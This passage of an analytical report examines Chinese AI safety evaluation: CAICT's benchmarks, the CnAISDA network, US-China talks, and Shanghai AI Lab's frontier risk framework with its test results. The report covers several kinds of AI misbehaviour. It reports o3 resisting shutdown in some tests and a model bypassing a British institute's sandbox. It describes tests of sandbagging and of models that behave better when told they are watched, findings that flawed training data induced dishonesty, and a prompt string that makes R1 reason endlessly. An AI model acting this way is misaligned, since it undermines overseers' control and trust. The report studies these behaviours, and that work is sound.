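The 6% figure describes R1's reasoning, not its final answers. R1 might mention a forbidden subject in its reasoning and then decline to discuss it, and this would still count towards the 6%. That could be a real leak if users can read the reasoning, because a filter that checks only final answers would miss it. But the figure doesn't show that 6% of R1's answers are harmful, let alone that R1 can help someone build a weapon. It also depends on the questions, since a model asked about a sensitive subject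 can hardly work out how to respond without mentioning it.

CAICT also reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher, or three times as high, when testers tried to induce it. Ding's summary doesn't give the starting rate, so the increase could be from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. The summary doesn't name the model either, and Ding notes that CAICT anonymised most of its reported results.

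CAICT also described a separate study in which Peking University researchers found that R1 could reason endlessly when given the prompt "The distance between two paths in a tree" or strings of random characters. An attacker could use this fault to tie up a company's computers with little effort.

### The 2026 round

CAICT invited companies to register for its first batch of tests in 2026, which it scheduled for June and July. It planned to issue certificates and publicise the results afterwards. The programme has five categories, and ChinAI picked out an example from each.

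| Category | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Internal safety of AI | Safety of coding models |
| Safety of AI platforms | Trustworthiness of the platforms on which developers build large models |
| Safety of AI applications | Safety of AI smartphones |
| AI used to improve security | Agents that automate security work |
| AI infrastructure | How autonomously AI writes code |

Of these examples, the coding test is the most relevant to whether a model would help an attacker. A high score on the test of security agents indicates skill that is useful to defenders but could be dangerous if misused. The range of products suits an alliance whose members mostly use or sell AI rather than train frontier models.

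CAICT has also begun separate tests for AI agents. On 21 April 2026 it opened the first evaluations of "skills", packages that connect an agent to outside tools, data and services. The weekly industry bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026) lists 15 indicators and more than 70 detailed items, grouped under trustworthy execution, controllable scheduling, and compliance and reliability. CAICT was responding to complaints about cost, poor coordination and security holes. The evaluations are therefore partly quality control, and a company could want the certificate for that reason alone.

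### Why loss of control ranks below data leaks

In its November 2025 report, CAICT proposed ranking risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Severe harms that are likely and already occur in current systems get high priority. Concordia AI reports that CAICT gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, since the harm is relatively small but likely and the technology is mature. CAICT gave medium-to-low priority to loss of control over artificial general intelligence because it considered the potential harm very severe but thought it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature.

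This method is reasonable for deciding which faults companies should fix first, but less suitable for deciding which tests to develop. A technology that doesn't yet exist is unlikely to cause harm soon, so a future danger scores low on both likelihood and maturity for much the same reason. Evaluators also need time to design a test before they need to use it. CAICT partly accepted this point, calling for long-term monitoring and technical preparation as AI grows more capable.

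CAICT was aware of the problem despite the low ranking. In a 2023 paper, it cited researchers' warnings that powerful AI could surpass human intelligence and become the dominant force on Earth. Its January 2026 report described an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in seven of 100 tests. The report also discussed ways of catching models that conceal their abilities, such as disguising a test as a routine task or monitoring the model's reasoning. The methods it cited came from Western groups such as Anthropic, Apollo Research and OpenAI. In the same report, CAICT described the AIIA's own benchmark as covering content safety, data security and ethics.

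CAICT said in November that this difference arises because foreign evaluators emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. Companies need to meet those requirements to do business in China, so they have a reason to enter tests of compliance. They have much less to gain commercially from finding out that a model conceals its abilities.

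Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse gets even less attention. Concordia AI found no discussion of it in the November report and called the omission surprising, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed these risks. In January CAICT wrote that the probability of events such as the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons is hard to calculate. Capability tests would provide some of the evidence needed to estimate it. The closest the benchmark's first round came to such a test was a category on dangerous chemicals, which counted a refusal as a safe answer regardless of the model's capabilities.

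## CnAISDA, the network that represents China's evaluators abroad

CAICT is one of eight institutions in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself abroad as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. The British and American institutes are government offices that test advanced models themselves, while CnAISDA is a coalition of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks. The members that test models do so in their own names.

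### From a Party decision to a launch in Paris

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the British and American governments announced the first two AI safety institutes. China attended and signed the closing declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from frontier AI. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They found that after the summit a small group of well-connected Chinese experts wanted their own institute so that they could take part in the international discussions.

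At its Third Plenum in July 2024, the Party leadership called for oversight systems for AI safety but didn't say which risks the systems should cover. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while a senior official from Jiangsu province, writing in the People's Daily, also asked for research on "frontier safety technology". None of this required a national institute, but it gave several groups an opening, and they began competing to become one.

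A Shanghai group launched that July and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance in September, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). Zeng Yi, the professor who leads the Beijing institute, had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In a September speech at the United Nations, he showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. A website with the same Chinese name was online by then, but it named no people or organisations. In November, AI policy experts in Beijing observed that China had still not announced its official counterpart.

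CnAISDA launched on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan, who chaired the event, called the network China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and said it would represent China in dealings with institutes abroad. This account comes from *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Xue heads the institute, which helped organise the launch.

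The network presented a founding initiative in Paris, in English and Chinese versions. The English version proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls for early warnings about such systems but mentions no thresholds. The difference matters to evaluators because they could test a model against a threshold, while a warning without one might rest only on an expert's opinion.

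### Members and leading figures

| Member | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Organisational hub, with the network's address and phone number |
| Peking University | Academic research |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research on AI ethics and safety, including Zeng Yi's |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Brings AI researchers together; has worked with Singapore on adversarial testing |
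| Shanghai AI Lab | Builds and tests large models |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Co-organised the Paris launch |
| CAICT | Runs voluntary safety tests for industry |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Supports industry associations and advises the government |

CCID is an unusual member. It belongs to the industry ministry, coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor association, and had previously played only a small part in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggested that it might provide administrative support or advocate for industrial development among members more concerned with safety. The Beijing and Shanghai institutes that had competed for the role did not become members, although the network's website lists Zeng among its experts.

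CnAISDA had no named director at its launch. Its best-known public advocate is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads a security studies centre at Tsinghua. In a newspaper article about the launch, she defended open models against Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find faults.

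Andrew Yao, who gives the network scientific standing, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He told the Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would "be eliminated" if it did nothing about AI systems far more powerful than people. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 ethical norms on human control of AI.

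The website also lists Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Wei Kai of CAICT among its leaders. Zhou chairs TC260's AI safety working group and Wei is a vice-chair, so they can put ideas from the network into Chinese standards. These positions probably give them more influence over domestic testing than CnAISDA itself has.

### Why a coalition and not a new agency

Singer and colleagues think the government wanted to avoid choosing a single institution for the role. Several had plausible claims to it, and picking one would have demoted the others, some of which answer to ministries with their own ambitions in AI. A coalition let all of them speak for China abroad while keeping their existing work at home. It also left the government free to decide later who should supervise frontier models.

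Canada, France and India had also spread their institutes' work across existing organisations, so a network was no longer an unusual design by February 2025. CnAISDA differed from the French and Indian bodies in its stated concern with catastrophic risk.

The coalition also imposed no new duties on Chinese developers. DeepSeek had released its R1 model only weeks earlier, and China's leaders were eager for AI to support economic growth. Singer and colleagues concluded that the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. The network's name reflects both priorities, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

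It is unclear how closely the government supervises the network. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support", and an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed this. That support does not make the network a government office or give it any powers.

### What it had in 2025 and what has changed

In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest reported in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, and was not yet set up for significant independent research, evaluation or policy work. The article drew largely on their June paper, which said more cautiously that the network did not "appear" to have separate staff or money, so it only weakly confirms the earlier finding. The English-only website does fit their view that CnAISDA was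 built for foreigners.

At the World AI Conference in July 2025, CnAISDA hosted panels with international experts on subjects such as risks from AI agents and ways to verify agreements. It also reissued the industry alliance's voluntary safety commitments with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. Elmgren and colleagues noted that DeepSeek, which had signed the original commitments, was missing from the second round. A reader's comment under their article disputed this, saying the new document was a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed.

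By July 2026 the network was paying more attention to testing. At that year's conference it held a closed workshop on evaluation, standards and cooperation for more than 70 people, including embassy officials and members of British, American, Singaporean and Indian delegations. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, lists the presentations. Yao described his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation of frontier models, and warned of misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of human thinking. Xu Wei, also of Tsinghua, spoke about benchmarks. Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Lab presented a "maturity model", a scale for rating AI safety capability.

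The network's stated mission has also grown. In Paris, its organisers described it mainly as a representative in dialogues with foreign institutes. According to the 2026 account, the network will also advance research on evaluating frontier AI and promote safety standards. But the work presented at the workshop came from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab. The account lists the same eight members as in 2025 and mentions no staff, budget or tests of CnAISDA's own, so it is unclear whether the network has acquired any of these since the October 2025 finding.

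### Does China already have a safety institute in pieces?

Elmgren and colleagues judged that China had created an "engagement platform" instead of a supervision system. In their view, CnAISDA represents China's evaluators abroad, but China still lacks a safety institute. Many observers had expected the Third Plenum's call to produce a national institute that would test frontier models.

Paul Triolo, writing in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, believes foreigners have been asking the wrong question. China often governs strategic technologies such as semiconductors through overlapping institutions, and he sees AI safety developing the same way. In his account, Shanghai AI Lab builds many of the technical tools for evaluation, while Tsinghua and Zeng's Beijing institute work out which risks to test and how the results should fit into governance. The absence of one central office would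 then be a poor guide to how much evaluation takes place.

The two views can be compared by listing the main jobs of a safety institute and asking who does each one in China.

| Job | Who does it in China | Is that body in CnAISDA? |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for safety problems | Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and others | Yes, in these two cases |
| Research evaluation methods | Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab and others | Yes, in these two cases |
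| Write technical standards | TC260 | No, but two members' leaders help run its safety group |
| Represent the country to foreign institutes | CnAISDA | It is the network itself |
| Check services before launch, with power to refuse | CAC, mainly for content | No |
| Demand unreleased models and test them for dangerous capabilities | No body known to have this right | No |
| Give one official judgement of a model's risk | No body known to have this task | No |

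Triolo is right about the first four rows. CnAISDA's lack of paid staff does not mean that nobody in China tests frontier models. But his point does not extend to the last three rows. The CAC can stop a launch, but it is not in the network and its assessment does not measure dangerous capabilities. The members that can measure them have no known right to see a model before launch. Triolo acknowledged this in the case of Shanghai AI Lab, and said that China still had to combine its institutions' strengths into a trusted, independent national capability.

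Asia Society's mid-2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in Washington too. CAISI, the American evaluator, cannot license models or delay their release, and companies give it access voluntarily. A legal right to test models before release is therefore too strict a standard for whether a country has a safety institute. But CAISI has agreements to evaluate advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Triolo describes no comparable agreements between CnAISDA's members and China's leading developers.

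Such agreements would be harder to reach in China because some possible testers are also competitors. Alibaba or DeepSeek might hesitate to give an unreleased model to Shanghai AI Lab, which develops its own. CAICT has no competing models, but it belongs to a ministry that promotes the industry. A new agency could avoid both problems. A cheaper solution would be for the CAC to appoint members of the network as outside testers and require companies to cooperate with them. The CAC would then have to add tests for dangerous capabilities to an assessment designed for content.

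The lack of a single official judgement would matter most in an emergency. If CAICT rated a new model as low risk and Shanghai AI Lab found that it could help someone make a biological weapon, no member would be responsible for deciding between the two findings. CnAISDA could bring the two organisations together, but it has no known power to settle the dispute or tell the model's developer to delay its release.

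### A seat among the world's safety institutes

China had a practical reason to want a recognisable counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member, although individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. DigiChina thought the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the reason the country was left out of formal technical work such as joint tests, but could not tell whether the organisers had also wanted to exclude it.

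The creation of CnAISDA removed one obstacle to cooperation, but political obstacles remained. Singer and colleagues expected the network to struggle to find institutes willing to run joint tests, especially in the United States, where officials feared that technical cooperation would improve China's dangerous capabilities. American trade restrictions on BAAI made contact with the network even more awkward. Britain and Singapore looked like easier partners because the British institute had approached Chinese organisations before and Singapore had worked with BAAI.

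These contacts were with individual institutions, which shows a weakness of CnAISDA as a channel. A foreign evaluator that wants to compare test methods has to work with the people who run the tests, so going directly to Shanghai AI Lab or BAAI may be simpler. The network is more useful to a visitor who doesn't yet know whom to ask, or who needs assurance that the government approves of the meeting.

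### Accepting each other's test results

Participants in the 2026 workshop also discussed mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's standards or test results without repeating the work. For example, a Chinese laboratory could test whether a model can help with cyberattacks, and a regulator elsewhere could rely on its report. The two sides would first have to agree on what the test measures, how hard the testers must try to draw out the ability, and which laboratories they trust.

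Several people Alvin Wang Graylin met in Shanghai suggested, without his asking, an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. At a session on cooperation over artificial general intelligence, speakers proposed a looser arrangement, in which countries would keep their own rules but agree on "interfaces" between them: shared terms for AI incidents, a common form for reporting them, and thresholds for deciding which are urgent. Shared test suites and mutual recognition would help enforce it. The speakers' model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies reduced dangerous encounters while remaining adversaries.

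Graylin also described the sceptics' argument that, because Chinese regulators use safety tests largely to control information, recognising the results could make political censorship look like an international standard. He agreed with them about Beijing's motives but not about the consequences, because he thought even a limited arrangement would give each side a new way to check on the other. This risk seems manageable if recognition covers only specific tests, such as those for cyberattacks or weapons, and excludes any general certificate of *anquan*.

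Secrecy is a harder problem. Yao told the workshop that trust depends on open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can reproduce. But in June 2026 the American government ordered a classified process for judging the cyber abilities of frontier models, because public thresholds could reveal what its own cyber forces can do. The two governments can hardly recognise each other's results if one won't disclose its test. Publishing the questions from any test would also let developers train on them. Evaluators might avoid this by agreeing on a method in public and keeping the questions private, but then each side would have to trust the other's laboratories. Graylin's contacts doubted that the United States would honour any agreement.

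### What the US-China dialogue has agreed on testing

The United States and China first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the talks did not continue after the American administration changed. Asia Society blames this mainly on the choice of participants, who were diplomats and security officials without the expertise to judge frontier models or the authority to regulate them.

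Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart the AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Just before and during the visit, Chinese scholars proposed that the two countries cooperate on evaluation, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua suggested technical exchanges on safety evaluation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two sides to share evaluation methods and adversarial tests, but warned that China would not accept risk assessments defined by the United States alone. These were the scholars' own views, not official policy.

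The first session took place in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quoted China's commerce ministry. Days later the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The AI passages are almost the same, apart from Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". They commit the governments to exchange views on risks and benefits and to talk again by November, but do not mention testing.

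Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that Washington expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is the most specific official statement about evaluation to come out of the dialogue, but it expressed one side's expectation before a summit.

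The summit in Shenzhen on 19 November produced little that an evaluator could use. Trump favoured safeguards on a "minimal basis" but said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Bessent afterwards announced an understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On 20 November Trump said the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, Sky News Arabia reported.

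If the exchange Bessent expects takes place, each government will have to decide whom to send. CAISI is the obvious American candidate on technical grounds, though Asia Society notes that CAISI's assessments of Chinese models make it an awkward diplomatic partner. CnAISDA could assemble a Chinese team from its members, but the September texts give it no role, and its experts could not commit the CAC or any developer to a new test.

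A dialogue's subject would affect who should attend. Asia Society suggests that biological, nuclear and radiological misuse may be the easiest starting point, because neither government wants such capabilities to spread. It considers cyber threats especially sensitive because of American concern about intellectual property theft and revelations about Chinese operations against American infrastructure. Graylin would include cyber threats from criminals and other third parties. CAICT's published tests are strongest on malicious code and have little on biological or nuclear weapons, so a dialogue that began with those weapons would depend more on Shanghai AI Lab.

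## Shanghai AI Lab's risk framework and evaluations

Shanghai AI Lab tests models for biological and chemical misuse, which CAICT mostly does not cover. In July 2025, the lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a method for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The lab's technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the framework to 18 models that same month. Version 1.5 of the report followed in February 2026.

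### From a list of dangers to a decision on release

The laboratory tested for seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. These risks cover misuse, loss of control and systemic risk, three of the framework's four main categories.

Evaluators then set two thresholds for a risk. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, such as an AI system able to cause real-world destruction through cyberattacks. A yellow line is an early warning that a model has an ability that could contribute to that outcome.

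To set the lines, evaluators describe how the harm could happen in terms of the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability ("E-T-C"). In biology, the environment covers the skills and facilities of the people using the model, from novices working at home to groups with hundreds of researchers. The threat source is a way AI could add to the danger, such as by making a known pathogen easier to obtain. The capability might be diagnosing a failed laboratory procedure. The laboratory cites earlier research suggesting that such help would benefit novices and skilled individuals significantly, but large, well-trained groups less. In the tests for deception, the threat source is the model itself.

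The test results finally place the model in a zone, which determines what its developer should do.

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Release the model normally and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model |
| Red | Suspend development, release or both until the risk has fallen enough |

Developers could not fully follow the yellow instruction for 13 of the 18 models in the first report, because the weights were already public.

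### OpenCompass and Britain's Inspect

The laboratory ran its tests mainly on two open-source software platforms. It used OpenCompass, developed by the OpenMMLab team, to test general abilities such as coding, mathematics and knowledge. OpenCompass gives every model the same questions under the same settings and calculates the scores. The laboratory reused any results already on OpenCompass's public leaderboard.

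The laboratory used Inspect, free software from the UK AI Security Institute, to test the riskier subjects, including hacking challenges and all the biology and chemistry tests. Inspect can let a model use tools and work through multi-step tasks inside a sealed container, and it records what the model does.

Inspect makes the work easier to check, because a British evaluator could rerun many of the tests with the same software, public questions and published settings. This is a practical step towards the mutual recognition that CnAISDA's workshop discussed. Using Inspect doesn't mean that the British institute has approved the results, and two evaluators using it can still choose different tasks or give a model very different amounts of time and help.

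The laboratory had no special access to the models. It used the American companies' models through their ordinary online interfaces and ran most of the open ones on eight Nvidia A100 chips.

### Biology, from test questions to a zone

The first biology experiment used two sets of questions to test whether a model could troubleshoot laboratory procedures. BioLP-Bench contains 800 procedures with deliberate mistakes, and the model has to find the mistake that would ruin the experiment. In ProtocolQA, the model reads about an experiment that has gone wrong and chooses from several possible remedies.

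Human experts find 38.4% of the mistakes in BioLP-Bench and answer 79.0% of ProtocolQA correctly. The laboratory averaged the error rates on the two tests to get a "safety score", reasoning that a model that makes more mistakes is less useful to an attacker. The experts' score is (61.6% + 21.0%) / 2 = 41.3%, which the laboratory used as the yellow line. A model crosses the line by scoring lower, which means its average error rate is below the experts'.

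| | BioLP-Bench, correct | ProtocolQA, correct | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (yellow line) | 38.4% | 79.0% | 41% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.8% | 45% |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.6% | 63.9% | 46% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.0% | 69.4% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9% | 76.9% | 51% |

None of the 18 models crossed the threshold, but the margin was small. o4-mini was better than the experts at finding mistakes and stayed below the threshold only because it was worse at choosing remedies. The laboratory had also made little effort to draw out the models' full ability, and it warned that with more effort they might already be past the threshold.

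The second experiment tested both the models' dangerous knowledge and their safeguards. The laboratory used 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which covers subjects such as virus engineering. It also asked the models whether each of 510 proteins was toxic. To test whether the models would refuse, it used two further sets of 297 and 600 dangerous requests.

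The safety score is the average of four numbers: the error rates on the two knowledge tests and the refusal rates on the two sets of requests. The yellow line, at about 55%, is the score a model would get if it matched experts on WMDP (60.5% correct), got 80% of the proteins right, and refused 80% of each kind of request.

o4-mini got only 12.3% of the WMDP questions and 9.0% of the proteins wrong. It refused all the openly harmful requests but only 74.8% of the subtler ones. Its average was therefore about 49%, which puts it in the yellow zone. By the same arithmetic, 16 of the 18 models crossed the line. Qwen-3-32B was the lowest, at 21% with its reasoning switched on, and DeepSeek-V3 refused just 12.8% of the subtler requests.

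Only Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, stayed above the line. Llama's 64% score depended largely on its refusals. If a user retrained it to stop refusing without changing its knowledge, its score would drop to 20%. For an open-weight model, the capability and safeguard results would be more useful as separate scores with separate thresholds.

The laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. It said a firmer claim would need detailed study of the threats.

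### Results for the other risks

The laboratory also tested all 18 models on most of the other risks. Participants in its persuasion experiment talked to only some of the models, and the experiment's published results cover nine.

| Risk | Test | Main result | Yellow line | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking skills | 40 challenges from professional-level competitions | DeepSeek-R1 did best, solving 25% | 40% solved | Green |
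| Whole cyberattacks | 15 scenarios, with up to five attempts at each | Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, scoring 41.7% | Score of 50% | Green |
| Chemical weapons | Three knowledge tests and two sets of dangerous requests | DeepSeek-V3 refused only 3.3% of openly harmful requests | Safety score of 51.3% | Yellow not ruled out |
| Persuasion | Conversations with 8,913 people, and between models | Claude 4 Sonnet changed people's views in 63.1% of conversations | 60% persuaded | Most models yellow |
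| Dishonesty | The same questions, asked neutrally and then under pressure | Honesty ran from 45.2% (DeepSeek-V3) to 93.5% (Claude 4 Sonnet) | 40% honest | Mostly green |
| Hiding ability | 200 questions, with instructions to get a particular score | DeepSeek-V3 came within 11 points of the requested score on average | Safety score of 40% | Mostly green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Attacks on safeguards, with the model told whether anyone was watching | DeepSeek-R1 gave in to 13% when "watched" and 35% when not | Not a fixed human baseline | Green |

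For self-replication, the laboratory placed most models in the green zone and some reasoning models in the yellow. It gave no zone for collusion, because that risk depends on how many agents interact and can't be judged from one model's capability.

In the cyberattack tests, performance fell quickly as tasks became more realistic. Some models could exploit a single known flaw, but many got sidetracked when the laboratory added harmless computers to the network. None completed an attack that required breaking into one system and using it to reach the next. A few got past a badly configured firewall, but none got past a well-configured one.

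The persuasion verdict is harder to accept. The laboratory attributed it to the models' influence on people, yet only Claude 4 Sonnet passed the 60% line in conversations with people. Most of the high scores came from models persuading another model, o4-mini, whose answers shifted much more readily than people's did. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in 93.7% of its conversations with o4-mini. The results with people are also hard to interpret, because any movement in the intended direction counted as success. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B moved people in the intended direction in 41% of conversations and in the opposite direction in about 28%. Some of the movement may simply have been people giving a slightly different answer the second time.

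Two other tests measured something narrower than their names suggest. In the test for hiding ability, often called sandbagging, the laboratory told each model what score to get. A model that obeyed showed that it could follow the instruction, but not that it would decide by itself to look weak in front of an evaluator. The test for uncontrolled AI research checked whether models behaved better when they believed someone was monitoring them. This is useful to know, especially for DeepSeek-R1, but it doesn't show whether a model could design a more capable successor. A green result is therefore little evidence about the recursive self-improvement that worries China's official advisers.

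### What changed in version 1.5

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updates the tests for five of the seven risks and includes no new work on biological and chemical weapons or on collusion. The researchers tested 13 newer models, eight of them from Chinese companies, and stopped collecting results on 31 January 2026. They cited the spread of AI agents and the growing use of open models as reasons for the update.

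The cyberattack test, PACEbench, grew from 15 to 32 scenarios. AI45Lab's summary page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, gives results for ten models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 33.5%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 28.0%. The best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3-max, with 19.0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher in 2025, but the laboratory has since changed the test, so the lower scores don't mean that models have become worse at hacking.

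AI45Lab says that no model completed a multi-stage attack or got past production-grade defences. But in its results table, six models scored points for multi-stage attacks, and three models scored a third of the available points for attacks on defended systems. Partial credit might explain the discrepancy, as might easier firewalls, since the 2025 test included a deliberately weak one.

In persuasion tests on newer models, success rates ranged from 82.2% to 98.8%. The update focused on models persuading other models, so these figures can't be compared with the 63.1% success rate for persuading people in 2025.

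Liu and colleagues also studied how a model could become deceptive by accident. They found that a model could become dishonest in unrelated subjects when only 1–5% of the examples in its additional training were flawed. The CAC's 96% pass mark for training data concerns a different kind of fault, but the finding suggests that a low percentage of bad data is not necessarily harmless.

In another new experiment, the laboratory studied agents that save memories and build their own tools. These agents can pick up unsafe shortcuts as they work, and reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection. The laboratory also studied OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, an online community for AI agents, and taking part did not appear to make them less safe.

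The largest change was the attention to remedies. In one experiment, an attacking agent looked for weaknesses in a system and a defending agent repaired them. After five rounds, the defence succeeded about 90% of the time with the stronger models. In another, the laboratory trained models to resist manipulation, which reduced the shift in their opinions by up to 62%. These results are useful for protecting computer systems and models from attack, but they don't make it harder to misuse a model for biology.

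Liu and colleagues dropped the risk-zone column from their overview table, and the summary page reports scores without zones. The newer version gives more detail about individual tests, but omitting the zones makes it harder to see what a developer should do about a particular model.

### The 45-degree principle

The laboratory says that a principle called the "AI-45° Law" guides its evaluations. Its director, Zhou Bowen, is the principle's best-known advocate and co-wrote version 1.5. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, a 45-degree line shows safety and capability increasing equally. A developer below the line has made its models more capable without making them correspondingly safer.

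*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) adds five levels of trustworthiness for developers to work through: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. The levels are ordered by what a system can do, from interpreting the world correctly to working safely with people and other systems.

The principle is easy to understand as a statement of priorities, and it suits a government that wants both development and safety. It is much harder to use as a measurement, because the angle of a line depends on the units on each axis, and nobody has defined a unit of safety equal to a unit of capability.

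The 2025 report contains many graphs that plot capability against a safety score, and in several of them safety falls as capability rises. In the hacking challenges, for example, the more capable models had lower safety scores. But the laboratory calculated this score by subtracting the share of challenges solved from 100%, so a model that solves more of them is rated less safe by definition, however carefully its developer controls access to it.

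The capability scores are relative too. On each test, the best model in the sample gets 1 and the worst gets 0, with the others in between. Adding a stronger model to the sample can lower every other model's score even though none of them has changed. Such graphs can show that DeepSeek-R1 is better at hacking than Llama-3.1-8B, but not whether a developer is keeping to a 45-degree path from one year to the next.

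### Can these scores show that no model crossed a red line?

The 2025 report placed all the tested models in the green and yellow zones and said that none had crossed a red line, but its tests were mostly unable to detect a crossing. For cyberattacks, persuasion and deception, Shanghai AI Lab wrote that its methods could not properly assess the red lines. It wanted more realistic simulations and longer studies, and said that experts should make the final judgement on cyberattacks and deception. In biology and chemistry, it proposed only yellow lines.

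The yellow line for cyberattacks has a similar problem. The summary states that no model crossed it, but the chapter on cyberattacks says that the laboratory couldn't rule this out. DeepSeek-R1 solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges. If those were a random sample of similar challenges, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 41%, and the line is at 40%. Each model also had only one run at each challenge, with a limit of 30 messages, while a patient attacker could make more attempts and continue each one for longer.

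The laboratory chose several thresholds after seeing the results. It proposed the 40% threshold for hacking after learning that the best model had solved 25%, and it set the thresholds for persuasion and dishonesty in the same way. An evaluator who does this can set a threshold just above the highest score without intending to. The biological thresholds are better because they are based on the performance of human experts, although the expert baseline for WMDP came from two people.

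Even an accurate benchmark score is only a proxy for danger. The laboratory noted that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, answered 60–75% of the WMDP questions correctly, while studies of several models found that they gave people no significant advantage over using the internet. All 18 models beat the expert score on WMDP's biology questions, so these no longer separate the worrying models from the others. Making a weapon also involves open-ended problems and physical work, which multiple-choice questions don't test. The best evidence would come from an uplift study, which compares people who have a model's help with people who don't. The laboratory had not done one, and it lacked access to the Virology Capabilities Test, a private set of more hazardous questions.

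WMDP may make a model look more dangerous than it is, while a short test without tools may make it look safer. The laboratory's sample adds to the risk of underestimating danger because it did not include Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had already introduced stronger safeguards for that model because of its biological abilities, so a claim about "all recent frontier AI models" should have included it.

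The laboratory can reasonably defend cheap tests as a first step, since few institutions could afford an uplift study for 18 models. It described its automated biology benchmarks as a way to decide which models need a fuller assessment, and recommended extra precautions where it couldn't exclude a risk. If the benchmarks are used for screening, the yellow lines are the useful part of the framework, because they help evaluators decide where to spend more effort. But a screening test is only reassuring if it rarely misses a dangerous case, and nobody has yet compared these thresholds with what people can actually do with a model's help.

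The results also go out of date quickly. Version 1.5 describes what models could do in January 2026, and the newest Moonshot model it includes is Kimi K2. By that August, Kimi K3 had bypassed a sandbox at the British institute.

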